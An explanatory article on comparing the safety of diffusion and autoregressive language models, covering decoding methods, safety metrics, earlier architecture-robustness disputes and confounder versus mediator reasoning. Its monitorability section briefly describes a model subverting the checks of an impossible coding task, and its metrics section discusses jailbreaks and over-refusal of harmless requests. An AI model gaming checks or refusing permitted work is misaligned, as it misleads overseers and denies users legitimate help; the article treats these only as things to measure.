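# How to compare the safety of language models that are trained and decoded differently

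## Two ways of generating text, and how safety is measured

A language model assigns probabilities to text and uses them to generate new text. Nearly all the well-known ones write from left to right, one small piece at a time. Since 2025, a second kind, the diffusion language model, has grown large enough to compete with them. It starts from a meaningless draft of a whole passage and improves it over several rounds. The two kinds are different paradigms, meaning that each has its own training objective and its own way of generating text. Published studies disagree about which paradigm is safer. The comparison is difficult partly because any two models also differ in other ways, such as the data they learned from or the safety training that taught them to refuse harmful requests.

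### Writing from left to right

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. DiffusionGemma, a model from Google DeepMind, has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). An autoregressive (AR) model uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A sampling rule picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

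Take the sentence "The cat slept on the mat" and treat each word as one token. The model gives a probability for "The", then for "cat" after "The", then for "slept" after "The cat", and so on. The product of the six numbers is the probability of the sentence. For a sequence $x$ of $L$ tokens:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1})$$

This formula is exact, since any probability distribution over sequences factors in this way. Generation is restricted, however, because each token depends only on the tokens before it and cannot be changed once written. An AR model can therefore correct a mistake only in later tokens.

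### Refining a draft

Masked diffusion is the simplest diffusion method for text and the basis of most open-source diffusion models (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026, *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*). Training takes a real sentence, draws a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1, and hides each token with probability $t$ behind a placeholder called a mask. The model then predicts the hidden tokens, and only those predictions count towards the training loss. A weight of $1/t$ compensates for having fewer predictions when $t$ is small. Over many sentences, the model is trained on everything from a single missing token to a fully masked sentence.

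Generation starts from the blank page. Suppose a user has asked where the cat slept, and the program allows six tokens and three denoising steps, a denoising step being one pass in which the model updates its current draft. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, give a rule for such a pass. To move from masking level $t$ to a lower level $s$, the model predicts every masked token at once, and the program then masks a fraction $s/t$ of those predictions again, starting with the least confident. With levels of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the fractions are 2/3, 1/2 and 0. A run might go like this, with □ for a mask:

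| Step | Draft going in | Predictions masked again | Draft coming out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ □ □ | 4 of 6 | □ cat □ □ □ mat |
| 2 | □ cat □ □ □ mat | 2 of 4 | The cat □ □ the mat |
| 3 | The cat □ □ the mat | 0 of 2 | The cat slept on the mat |

Here the program filled in "mat" before "slept", so it could use words to the right of "slept" when predicting it, which an AR model cannot do. But it chose "slept" and "on" in the same pass, each without taking the other into account. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", which can result when "she sells" and "they sell" are both plausible. With more steps, the program makes fewer choices at once, and with six steps it would choose one word at a time.

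The number of steps is one setting of the decoder, the full procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. The decoder also sets the order in which tokens are generated, the length, the stopping rule and the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. AR models also have decoders, but with fewer settings.

The diffusion counterpart of the AR formula runs over drafts instead of positions. Let $x_T$ be the fully masked draft, $x_0$ the finished text, and the others the drafts in between. In the form that Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, set beside the AR one, the probability of a text is

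$$p(x_0)=\sum_{x_1,\dots,x_T} p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)$$

Each factor is one denoising step, and it depends on the whole current draft. The sum is there because many paths lead to the same sentence: "cat" and "mat" might have come first, or "The" and "on". Nobody can add up all the paths for a text of realistic length, so developers train against a bound on the probability. Nie and colleagues point out that this makes the likelihood scores of the two paradigms not directly comparable, which rules out the most obvious common yardstick. (When there is a prompt, it enters both formulas as an extra condition.)

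Plain masked diffusion has to fix the length of the text in advance. The usual solution is block diffusion, in which the model denoises one block, treats it as fixed context, and moves right to the next. Kuleshov and colleagues list block sizes of 32 tokens for one family of models and 256 for DiffusionGemma. DiffusionGemma therefore writes a 1,000-token answer as four blocks from left to right, using diffusion only within each block. With a block size of one token, the generation order would be the same as an AR model's, so the two paradigms are less distinct than their names suggest.

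Another variant of diffusion uses no masks. In masked diffusion, a word normally stays once it is filled in. After step 2 above, for example, "mat" cannot become "sofa" unless the decoder deliberately masks it again. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* gives this rigidity as the reason DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens instead. Its first draft is 256 random tokens. At each step, the model computes new probabilities for every position, and the decoder keeps the tokens that fit and replaces doubtful ones with new random tokens. The decoder runs for at most 48 steps and stops after about 12 on average.

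In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of revision when they asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning. By the fourth step, the draft contained the wrong answer, 9. Over the next three steps, the model filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. The finished text does not show the earlier answer.

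### The models that recur

Four diffusion models appear often in this literature, and they do not all have the same origin. LLaDA, from Renmin University of China and Ant Group, has 8 billion parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Nie and colleagues trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. LLaDA 1.5 is the same model after further post-training, according to *DiffuGuard* (2025). A successor, iLLaDA, was also trained from scratch, on 12 trillion tokens. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) does not include a fully matched AR comparison for iLLaDA because of limited computing power.

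Ye and colleagues made Dream 7B by training an AR model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a further 580 billion tokens to denoise masked text. This is conversion, meaning further training that turns an AR model's weights into a diffusion model. DiffusionGemma is also a conversion. Its developers started from the post-trained release of Gemma 4 26B A4B and used less than 10% of the original model's training tokens. DiffusionGemma is faster than the original but somewhat worse, and O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) recommended ordinary Gemma 4 where quality matters most when they announced the model in *DiffusionGemma*.

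The fourth model, Mercury 2, is a commercial product that Inception launched in February 2026. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* reports that the company likens it to an editor who revises a whole draft at once. Outsiders can use it only through a paid interface, so they cannot inspect its weights or check whether it began as an AR model.

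The same problem of comparison arises with state-space models such as Mamba, which carry earlier text forward in a compressed internal state, and with latent-reasoning models, which do part of their reasoning in vectors instead of words. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) shows that architecture alone can greatly change how much computation happens without a readable intermediate step.

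### What the safety scores count

The most familiar score is the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks that a judge rates as successful in drawing out undesirable behaviour. An attack is a harmful request. It is often reworded or disguised to get past safety training, and is then called a jailbreak. The judge, or grader, may be a person, a word-matching rule or another language model. If a tester sends 200 harmful requests and the grader marks 30 of the answers as harmful, the rate is 15%.

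The grader only stands in for the standard that matters, such as an expert's ruling on whether an answer breaks a policy. That standard can also be poor. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any answer containing the word "hibiscus", which would be precise but worthless. Most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusing harmful requests, but Chouldechova and colleagues say this assumption is coming under question. One reason to doubt it is that an incoherent answer isn't harmful either, so a model can get a low attack success rate by being bad at answering.

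A model can also get a low attack success rate by refusing too much. Over-refusal is the rejection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program. Testers measure over-refusal by sending only harmless prompts and counting refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 962 prompts from one benchmark and 214 from another. A language model sorts each reply into direct answer, direct refusal or indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share in the last two groups, averaged over the benchmarks. A model that declined every request would have an attack success rate of zero and an over-refusal rate of 100%, so neither rate means much without the other.

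The hallucination rate is the share of answers that state something false or unsupported, under the definition of a stated benchmark. Benchmarks define hallucination differently. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data (extrinsic) or with the text the user supplied (intrinsic), and distinguishes both from factual error. For example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 may answer that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. That answer has been false since the 2024 Paris games, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it is consistent with the training data.

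The meaning of a hallucination rate also depends on its denominator. *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) adapted the HalluLens tests and reports that LLaMA-3-8B, an AR model, wrongly refused 28.72% of short factual questions, answered 10.30% correctly, and had a hallucination rate of 85.94%. These figures add up to well over 100%, so they are consistent only if the hallucination rate covers just the questions the model tried to answer. Hallucinated answers would then make up about 61% of all questions. Two models with the same hallucination rate can therefore give users very different numbers of false statements if one refuses more often.

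Monitorability is how well an observer can infer stated facts about a model's behaviour from the text it writes, above all from its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before an answer. Engels and colleagues used three kinds of test, with a second language model as the monitor:

- In an intervention test, the experimenter changes the prompt in a way that shifts the model's behaviour, and the monitor has to detect the influence in the text.
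- A process test uses problems whose every solution passes through a known set of routes, say a named theorem, and the monitor looks for evidence of one.
- An outcome test relies on something that the result gives away. If a coding task is impossible and the checks pass anyway, the model must have subverted the checks, and the question is whether the text shows it.

For the first kind, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that adjusts for how much the change mattered. Suppose a model passes 80% of tasks when the prompt contains a hint and 40% when it does not. Half of its passes with the hint are due to the hint, and a monitor should be able to flag that half. If the monitor flags 40% of the passes, the score is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Scores are capped at 1. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues,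 2025) instead rates the reasoning itself for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output).

This list omits honesty because people commonly use the word for two different things. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy, meaning whether a model's beliefs match the facts. It defines honesty as whether a model's statements match its beliefs, and a belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. The test asks for that answer under neutral conditions, asks again under pressure to say something false, and counts a contradiction as a lie. Across 27 models, accuracy generally rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).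 A diffusion model that knows less than the AR model it is compared with would look less honest on an ordinary truthfulness test, even if it never lied.

### Confounders

In comparisons of language models, a confounder is a difference between two models, other than the one under study, that also affects the measured result. For example, Nie and colleagues gave LLaDA no reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that commonly follows supervised examples. They offer this as a reason why LLaDA scores slightly lower than the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA 3 on standard benchmarks. The lack of reinforcement learning could also explain a gap in attack success between those two models, and diffusion might have nothing to do with it.

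In *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that generating text by diffusion makes a model intrinsically more robust to jailbreaks designed for AR models. Guo and Tan conclude that current diffusion models hallucinate more than comparable AR models.

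## Architecture claims that changed once training was matched

Both of those claims attribute a measured difference to a model's architecture. From 2021 onwards, computer vision researchers had a similar dispute over whether one type of network was inherently harder to fool than another. That dispute is the closest precedent for the diffusion debate because it also concerned resistance to attack, and the models being compared had also been trained differently.

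### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

For most of the 2010s, the standard image classifier was the convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across a picture. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and relates them through self-attention, the operation that lets each token in a transformer language model draw on other tokens. By 2021, several papers had reported that vision transformers were much more robust than CNNs to both adversarial images and shifted data. Adversarial images are ones an attacker has altered, often invisibly, to cause a mistake. Shifted data means images unlike those in training, such as photographs taken in fog.

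Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, argued that earlier comparisons of the two architectures were unfair. Those comparisons typically set ResNet-50, a CNN with about 25 million parameters, against ViT-B, a transformer with about 86 million. The two models also differed in training data, training length and augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as blending two of them). Bai and colleagues instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, and trained both for 100 passes through the same ImageNet photographs. DeiT-S then classified 76.8% of unaltered images correctly, and ResNet-50 classified 76.9%.

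Against a very faint attack, DeiT-S still led slightly, classifying 22.1% of images correctly to ResNet-50's 17.8%. At the strength researchers normally use, both scored zero, so a useful comparison needs adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. With that training, DeiT-S led by about eight points or more. Bai and colleagues then changed only ResNet-50's activation function, a simple formula applied to each unit's output. They replaced ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with GELU, the smooth curve that transformers use, and the lead disappeared.

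A third attack pastes small textured patches onto the picture. Neither model had adversarial training for this test, and DeiT-S was 28 points ahead of ResNet-50. DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, an augmentation that, much like the attack, pastes part of one image into another. When ResNet-50 was trained with CutMix and one other augmentation, it outperformed DeiT-S.

| Attack | ResNet-50 before | Change to ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 after | DeiT-S |
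|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 32.3% | GELU | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| AutoAttack | 26.4% | GELU | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Texture patches | 19.7% | Two augmentations | 52.4% | 47.7% |

(PGD repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whichever direction most increases the model's error. AutoAttack combines several attacks.)

Copying one model's whole training recipe to the other did not work in either direction. The transformer's optimizer made ResNet-50's adversarial training collapse, and the transformer's augmentations made it unstable. On the CNN's recipe, DeiT-S's accuracy against PGD fell from 40.3% to 31.9%, about level with the unmodified ResNet-50. Even with its own augmentations, DeiT-S at first reached only about 4% against a weaker version of PGD. That rose to about 44% when Bai and colleagues phased the augmentations in over the first ten passes through the training data. Stopping at the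 4% run would have put the CNN far ahead, and using the CNN's recipe for both models would have shown a tie.

The result shows that a CNN can match the transformer's adversarial robustness without self-attention, which had been the usual explanation for it. It doesn't show that architecture is irrelevant to robustness, because GELU is also, strictly, part of the network rather than its training.

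On shifted data, the transformer kept its lead. Bai and colleagues tried ResNet-50 with the full DeiT-S recipe and then searched for the best combination of optimizer, schedule and augmentation:

| Test | ResNet-50, usual recipe | ResNet-50, DeiT-S recipe | ResNet-50, best recipe | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, difficult real photographs (accuracy) | 3.2% | 4.5% | 6.3% | 12.2% |
| ImageNet-C, corrupted images (error score, lower is better) | 57.9 | 55.6 | 52.3 | 48.0 |
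| Stylized-ImageNet, misleading textures (accuracy) | 8.3% | 8.2% | 10.8% | 13.0% |

They concluded that the key to this gap was the self-attention-like architecture, not training. That slightly understates the role of training, since the best training recipe closed about a third of the gap on ImageNet-A and more than half of it on the other two tests. But a substantial difference remained. The gap was smaller but still present when they trained for 300 passes and compared DeiT-S with ResNet-101, a CNN twice its size with similar ordinary accuracy; DeiT-S scored 19.2% on ImageNet-A and ResNet-101 scored 17.6%.

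### What the rechecks found

About a year later, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) contradicted the surviving half of the claim in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, which shares two authors with the 2021 study. They trained every model with the 300-pass DeiT recipe and kept computation roughly equal. They then gave the CNN three features of transformers other than attention: an input stage that cuts the image into large patches, filters that cover a wider area, and fewer activation and normalization layers. One such CNN scored 18.6% on Stylized-ImageNet, against 16.2% for DeiT-S and 9.9% for ResNet-50. It also scored slightly higher than DeiT-S on corrupted images and about four points higher on both sketches and artistic renditions.

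The gap that remained after training was matched closed when researchers also matched more of the network. Bai and colleagues were right that architecture mattered here, but probably wrong about which part. A comparison of two complete designs can't separate the effect of attention from the effects of their other differences.

Wang and colleagues did not include ImageNet-A among their four main tests, although the 2021 gap had been widest there in relative terms. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) used it to test newer models that had been pretrained on a larger set of images. ConvNeXt-B, a modern CNN, scored 52.6%, and Swin-B, a transformer of almost the same size, scored 49.7%. One size up, the transformer scored higher, with 59.5% to the CNN's 58.2%. They found no clear winner across all their tests, which also covered calibration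 and the detection of unfamiliar images.

Pinto and colleagues also objected to the 2021 method of Bai and colleagues, which cut DeiT's training from 300 passes to 100 and removed some of its usual techniques. This matched its training to ResNet-50's but lowered its performance. Someone choosing a model wants to see each candidate at its best, so Pinto and colleagues kept the standard recipes. A difference between two of their models could come from the recipe, which makes the approach of Bai and colleagues better for finding what caused a difference.

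The adversarial half has held up better, in that later work also finds that training matters more than the family of network. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) first used basic adversarial training, which gave a small ConvNeXt 37.1% robust accuracy and a comparable vision transformer 31.8%. They then initialized both networks from well-trained ordinary models, added heavy augmentation, trained for longer and gave both a convolutional input stage, which raised the scores to 49.5% and 48.1%. These changes added 12 to 16 points and left a gap of only 1.4 points between the two families.

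Even that small lead depended on the type of attack. These figures are for attacks that limit the change to any single pixel, the kind used in training. When Singh and colleagues tested two versions of an attack that limits the total change across the image, the transformer was about two points ahead on both.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is a larger recheck. It covers 1,440 separately tuned configurations, which combine 40 pretrained networks, two training objectives, three ways of fine-tuning and six data sets. After full fine-tuning, a convolutional network came first on all six data sets. The study used only small data sets and models of 5 to 90 million parameters. It also gave each network the same amount of compute for tuning instead of the same number of trials, which favours networks that need less compute to train.

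Some recent papers still credit transformers with greater robustness. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports that three vision transformers cluster together and are more robust than CNNs, though the best CNNs can be comparable. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a survey, repeats the correction on adversarial attacks but still says self-attention makes transformers more robust by making them favour shape over texture. Not all later work has favoured CNNs, and *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 regularization method that made vision transformers the more robust of the two. The evidence best supports the view that neither family is inherently safer, and that the ranking depends on the training, the attack and the particular models.

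### Three older reversals

Similar corrections have happened elsewhere in machine learning. In 2017 the standard language model was the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997 that reads text one token at a time and updates an internal memory. Researchers had reported large improvements from newer recurrent designs on the Penn Treebank, a small text dataset. The usual score was perplexity, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that come next. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

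*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the old and new designs using the same parameter budget and the same automatic search over settings such as learning rate and dropout.

| Model, about 24 million parameters | Published perplexity | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
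| NAS cell, designed by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

All three models improved, the LSTM by 20 points and the others by three or four. The published LSTM figure dated from 2014, and a slightly larger LSTM had since reached 69.0, so the newer designs' real lead was smaller than the table suggests. Melis and colleagues estimated that rerunning the same model with a new random seed moved perplexity by about 0.4, and they treated a gap of 1.0 as reliable, so the LSTM's lead of 1.4 over the NAS cell is just large enough. They could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the inventors of the newer designs had already tuned them thoroughly. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently found that a well-tuned plain LSTM beat more complicated designs. Transformers soon replaced all of these models.

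Generative adversarial networks (GANs) had a similar problem. A GAN makes images by training two networks against each other, one producing pictures and the other trying to tell them from real ones. Researchers had proposed many variants, which differed mostly in the formula the networks optimize. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven of them, using essentially the same network for each. The team tried 100 random combinations of settings for each variant on each of four image collections, then retrained the best version 50 times. They scored the results by Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike.

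No GAN variant scored best on every dataset. WGAN-GP had the best score on photographs of celebrities, at 30.0 (lower is better), but the worst of the seven on handwritten digits, at 20.3, where an early version of the GAN scored 6.8. With enough tuning, a "bad" variant could beat a "good" one that had been tuned less. Lucic and colleagues argued that a best score means little unless the tuning budget is reported with it.

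Lucic and colleagues concluded that no variant consistently beat that early version, but one variant, WGAN, had a better average score on all four collections, although by only 0.1 on the digits. They also warned that larger networks might reveal bigger differences. Later, *StudioGAN* (2022) brought 30 GANs into one code library and identified common practices that make evaluations unfair. By then, diffusion models were replacing GANs in image generation.

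In the third case, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*) rebuilt more than 40 proposed improvements to the transformer in one code library and compared each with a plain transformer of 223 million parameters. Most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mainly small changes, changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes that their inventors had developed in the same library. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its work, and all six who replied confirmed that the new versions were correct.

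Unlike the LSTM and GAN studies, this one kept the settings the same for every variant, on the view that a useful improvement should work without special tuning. A modification that needs a different learning rate will fail this test, even if it would win after a fair search over settings.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer proposals and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained a baseline and 19 modifications on the same 23 billion tokens and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. Three training runs of the baseline had a mean score of 48.3% and a standard deviation of 0.2 points, which they used to judge the other results. Six modifications looked better than the baseline, six looked worse and seven were indistinguishable from it. Only two improvements remained after correcting for the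 19 tests. One, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three random seeds. The other, Softpick, which sets weak attention weights to exactly zero, gained 0.9 points.

The study also shows that a matched comparison can mislead if it uses the wrong measure. A modification called Sigmoid Attention was only 2.4% worse than the baseline at predicting held-out text, but its benchmark average was 16 points lower.

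### Differences that survived

Some of the modifications that Narang and colleagues found useful are now standard. One is SwiGLU, a change to the layers between attention steps, which Zhao and colleagues included in the baseline they compared newer ideas against. GELU's benefit in adversarial training has also held up. Singh and colleagues cite several studies in which smooth activation functions improved robustness on both large and small images.

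The clearest surviving difference between whole architectures is that transformers copy text better than state-space models. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, gave a proof as well as experiments. The internal state of a state-space model has a fixed size. If that state holds $b$ bits, it has at most $2^b$ possible values, so the model can produce at most $2^b$ different copies. There are $V^L$ possible texts of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$. For a text drawn at random, then,

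$$P(\text{exact copy}) \le \frac{2^b}{V^L}$$

A state of 1,000 bits cannot reliably hold more than 212 random letters, at about 4.7 bits each. Real models have much larger states but face the same kind of limit. A transformer avoids it by keeping a record of every earlier token, which takes more memory as the text grows. In experiments, transformers learned to copy more efficiently than state-space models. Pretrained transformers were also much better than pretrained state-space models at copying and looking up information in a prompt.

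*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared transformers with two kinds of state-space model, Mamba and Mamba-2. Each model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The state-space models equalled or beat the transformer on many tasks, but did worse on tasks that depend on copying or on learning from examples in the prompt, such as finding a number in a phone book. A hybrid in which only 7% of the layers used attention beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. These results support the claim that transformers copy better than state-space models, but not that they are better overall.

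This claim had several advantages over the ones that reversed. Its mechanism predicts where the difference should appear, and the difference appeared there and not everywhere. The mechanism does not depend on a learning rate or a choice of augmentation, so tuning cannot remove the limit. The result also held from small synthetic tasks to models with billions of parameters, whereas HybridNorm's gain did not hold when model size increased from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters.

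Most claims about safety will not come with a proof, but an experimenter can still test them by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the effect changes too. Replacing ReLU with GELU was one such test. Another contradicted the belief that self-attention explained robustness on shifted data, because CNNs gained the same robustness without it. To test the claim of He and colleagues about jailbreaks in this way, an experimenter would alter only the specific step of diffusion that supposedly blocks an attack, then measure the attack success rate again.

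A plausible mechanism for an architecture's advantage still needs to be tested. Self-attention lets a network relate distant parts of an image, which seemed likely to help it ignore misleading details. Pinto and colleagues tested this by joining each simple image of a digit to a more complex photograph, so that either half was enough to give the right answer. Almost all the networks, including transformers, relied on the digit and ignored the photograph. When the digits were random, their accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance.

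### Why these cases do not give a rate of reversal

Researchers tend to recheck architecture claims that are prominent or that they already doubt, and a surprising reversal attracts more attention than a confirmation. These cases are therefore not a random sample, and they can't show that most architecture claims are false.

This selection can have a large effect. Suppose a field has produced 1,000 architecture claims, and 200 of them would reverse under matched training. If researchers recheck half of those 200 but only one in twenty of the other 800, they will do 140 rechecks and find 100 reversals. The reversal rate among published rechecks will be 71%, but the rate among all 1,000 claims is 20%.

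Studies that test a whole list of proposals and report every result are better evidence, but their results still depend on which proposals were chosen. Zhao and colleagues state that their list is neither complete nor a random sample, and they limit their conclusion to the modifications on it. The survival rate also depends on the definition of success. In their data, six of the 19 modifications beat the baseline by the loosest standard, five under a moderate correction for multiple tests, and two under a strict one. Only one of those two could also be trained at the larger size. The survival rate in this single experiment therefore ranges from 5% to 32%.

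It is also hard to decide what counts as a reversal. The vision claim was half reversed in 2021 and more fully in 2022, so a tally could count it as one case or two. Comparisons between diffusion and AR language models are hard to classify too. One apparent advantage for diffusion was clearly an error, caused by low numerical precision during sampling. But the ranking of the two paradigms can also change with the training budget, and then both results may be correct.

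## Stating the claim and choosing a design that can test it

An experimenter comparing diffusion and autoregressive models first has to decide which part of the system is supposed to be safer. The text a user sees depends on the model's weights, the decoder and, in a commercial product, the filters and instructions the company adds. "Diffusion models are safer" could be a claim about any of these, and evidence for one claim may be irrelevant to another.

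### Three claims in one sentence

The weights claim is that training a model to denoise text gives it safer weights than training it to predict the next token. A developer deciding how to build its next model needs to know whether this is true. The claim is about diffusion training in general, so a result for one pair of models is only weak evidence for it.

The decoder claim is that, for a given set of weights, denoising produces safer text than writing from left to right. This matters to an engineer who has already chosen the weights but can still change how to run them. Google recommends settings for DiffusionGemma, including a temperature that falls from 0.8 to 0.4 during denoising, but anyone who downloads the weights can choose others. He et al. make a decoder claim when they credit the denoising process with suppressing unsafe text. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation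 in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also makes a decoder claim, because it describes a way to reduce harmful output without changing the model's parameters.

Some systems use diffusion in a way that should leave safety unchanged. In *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (2026), diffusion speeds up generation by drafting several tokens at once, and the program accepts or rejects them so that the finished text follows the original AR model's probabilities. The system's attack success rate should therefore differ from the original's only by chance, and a large difference would suggest a bug.

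The product claim is that people who use a released diffusion system will encounter less harm than people who use a released AR system. Buyers and regulators need to know whether this is true, and they are judging the whole product, including the company's filters, default settings and safety training. Outsiders can test only this claim on Mercury 2 because they cannot access its weights.

Tests of a model's bare weights do not settle a claim about the safety of a product built on it. NVIDIA, which distributes DiffusionGemma, notes in its catalogue that the model's safety evaluations ran without safety filters, to assess the raw model. In its model card, *diffusiongemma 26b a4b it*, NVIDIA tells developers who build the model into a larger system to test that system again with data from their own use.

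In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity a comparison is meant to estimate. One example is "the difference in attack success rate between DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 on these 200 requests, each with its recommended settings and no filters." This wording is specific enough for a reader to see that it is not the product claim, whereas "the safety of diffusion" is too vague to be an estimand.

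### Confounders and mediators

The next decision is what to make equal between the two models. A causal graph, which draws arrows from causes to effects, helps with this. In the graph, the paradigm affects the weights and the decoder, which both affect the text, and the text affects the safety score. Part of the paradigm's effect on the score passes through things a tester can measure, such as answer length and model capability.

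Other arrows start from the developer, who chooses the training data and safety training as well as the paradigm. Because the data and safety training also shape the weights, they are confounders, like the reinforcement learning that LLaDA lacked, and the experimenter should match them across models.

Matching models on data and safety training removes the bias from an underlying cause that nobody can measure, such as a laboratory's budget, if that cause affects safety only through those two factors. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) goes through 17 small causal graphs and shows for each whether controlling for a variable reduces bias or adds it. In two of them, an unmeasured cause affects both the treatment and the outcome, and controlling for a variable on the path between that cause and either one is enough to remove the bias.

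The paradigm may itself change answer length and capability, which would make them mediators. An experimenter who wants to measure the paradigm's total effect should not match on them, because matching removes part of that effect.

Test results cannot show whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. *Sensitivity analysis for mistakenly adjusting for mediators in estimating total effect* points out that the two look the same in terms of statistical association. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs to know how the models were made, and can ask whether the variable would have changed if the same developer had switched paradigm and kept everything else the same. Answer length might have changed, so it may be a mediator, whereas the training data would have stayed the same and can only be a confounder.

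Whether a difference between models is a confounder or a mediator can depend on how the paradigm is defined. On seven benchmarks, DiffusionGemma wrote about 4,000 tokens per answer in its reasoning mode, and Gemma 4 wrote about 7,200. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the last stage of training, which rewards good answers and teaches the model to finish in fewer steps, nearly halved the length of the model's output. Engels and colleagues call its shorter chains of thought a potential confounder. That is right if the question is about denoising in general, because another developer could leave that stage out, but length is a mediator if the question is about diffusion models as Google builds them.

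Capability is harder still to handle, because more training data increases it and diffusion training may reduce it. Matching models on capability would remove both influences. To estimate the total effect, it is better to match the training data and let capability vary.

### How matching can remove a real effect

Suppose a tester sends the same 1,000 harmful requests to an AR model and a diffusion model that had the same training data and safety training. Suppose also that the diffusion model tends to write short answers, which are less often harmful because they leave out details.

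| | AR model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 200, of which 20 harmful (10%) | 800, of which 80 harmful (10%) |
| Long answers | 800, of which 320 harmful (40%) | 200, of which 80 harmful (40%) |
| All answers | 340 harmful (34%) | 160 harmful (16%) |

The diffusion model's attack success rate is 18 points lower because diffusion shortened its answers. It gave 180 fewer harmful answers, which benefits the people those answers would have harmed. A tester who compares short answers only with short ones and long only with long will find no difference in either row, and may wrongly conclude that diffusion has no effect on safety.

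Matching can also reverse the result. Suppose 15% of the diffusion model's short answers and 45% of its long ones were harmful. Its overall rate would be 21% (210 harmful answers), still 13 points lower than the AR model's. When answers were matched on length, its rate would be 5 points higher.

Epidemiologists call this overadjustment. It can make an effect look larger, although many have assumed that it only makes effects look smaller. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulation of education and breast cancer, in which education lowers the risk by reducing smoking but raises it by other routes. Higher education raised the risk by 2 percentage points in total, but after adjustment for smoking the increase appeared to be 13 points.

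Their rule for predicting how adjusting for a mediator changes an estimate also applies to language models. Adjustment shrinks the estimate if the effect through the mediator and the effect by all other routes have the same sign, and exaggerates the estimate or reverses its sign if they have opposite signs. The rule assumes that the mediator works in the same way under both treatments, and it holds for differences and ratios of rates but not always for odds ratios. Logistic regression on attack results gives odds ratios, which can shift when the analyst adds a variable that is neither a confounder nor a mediator.

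Matching answers on length removes part of the effect, and it can also add a bias that the table does not show. Some requests, such as one for detailed instructions, may draw answers that are both longer and more harmful. If the diffusion model writes at length only for those requests, while the AR model writes at length for nearly everything, then comparing their long answers means comparing answers to different requests. Cinelli and colleagues include this structure among their bad controls.

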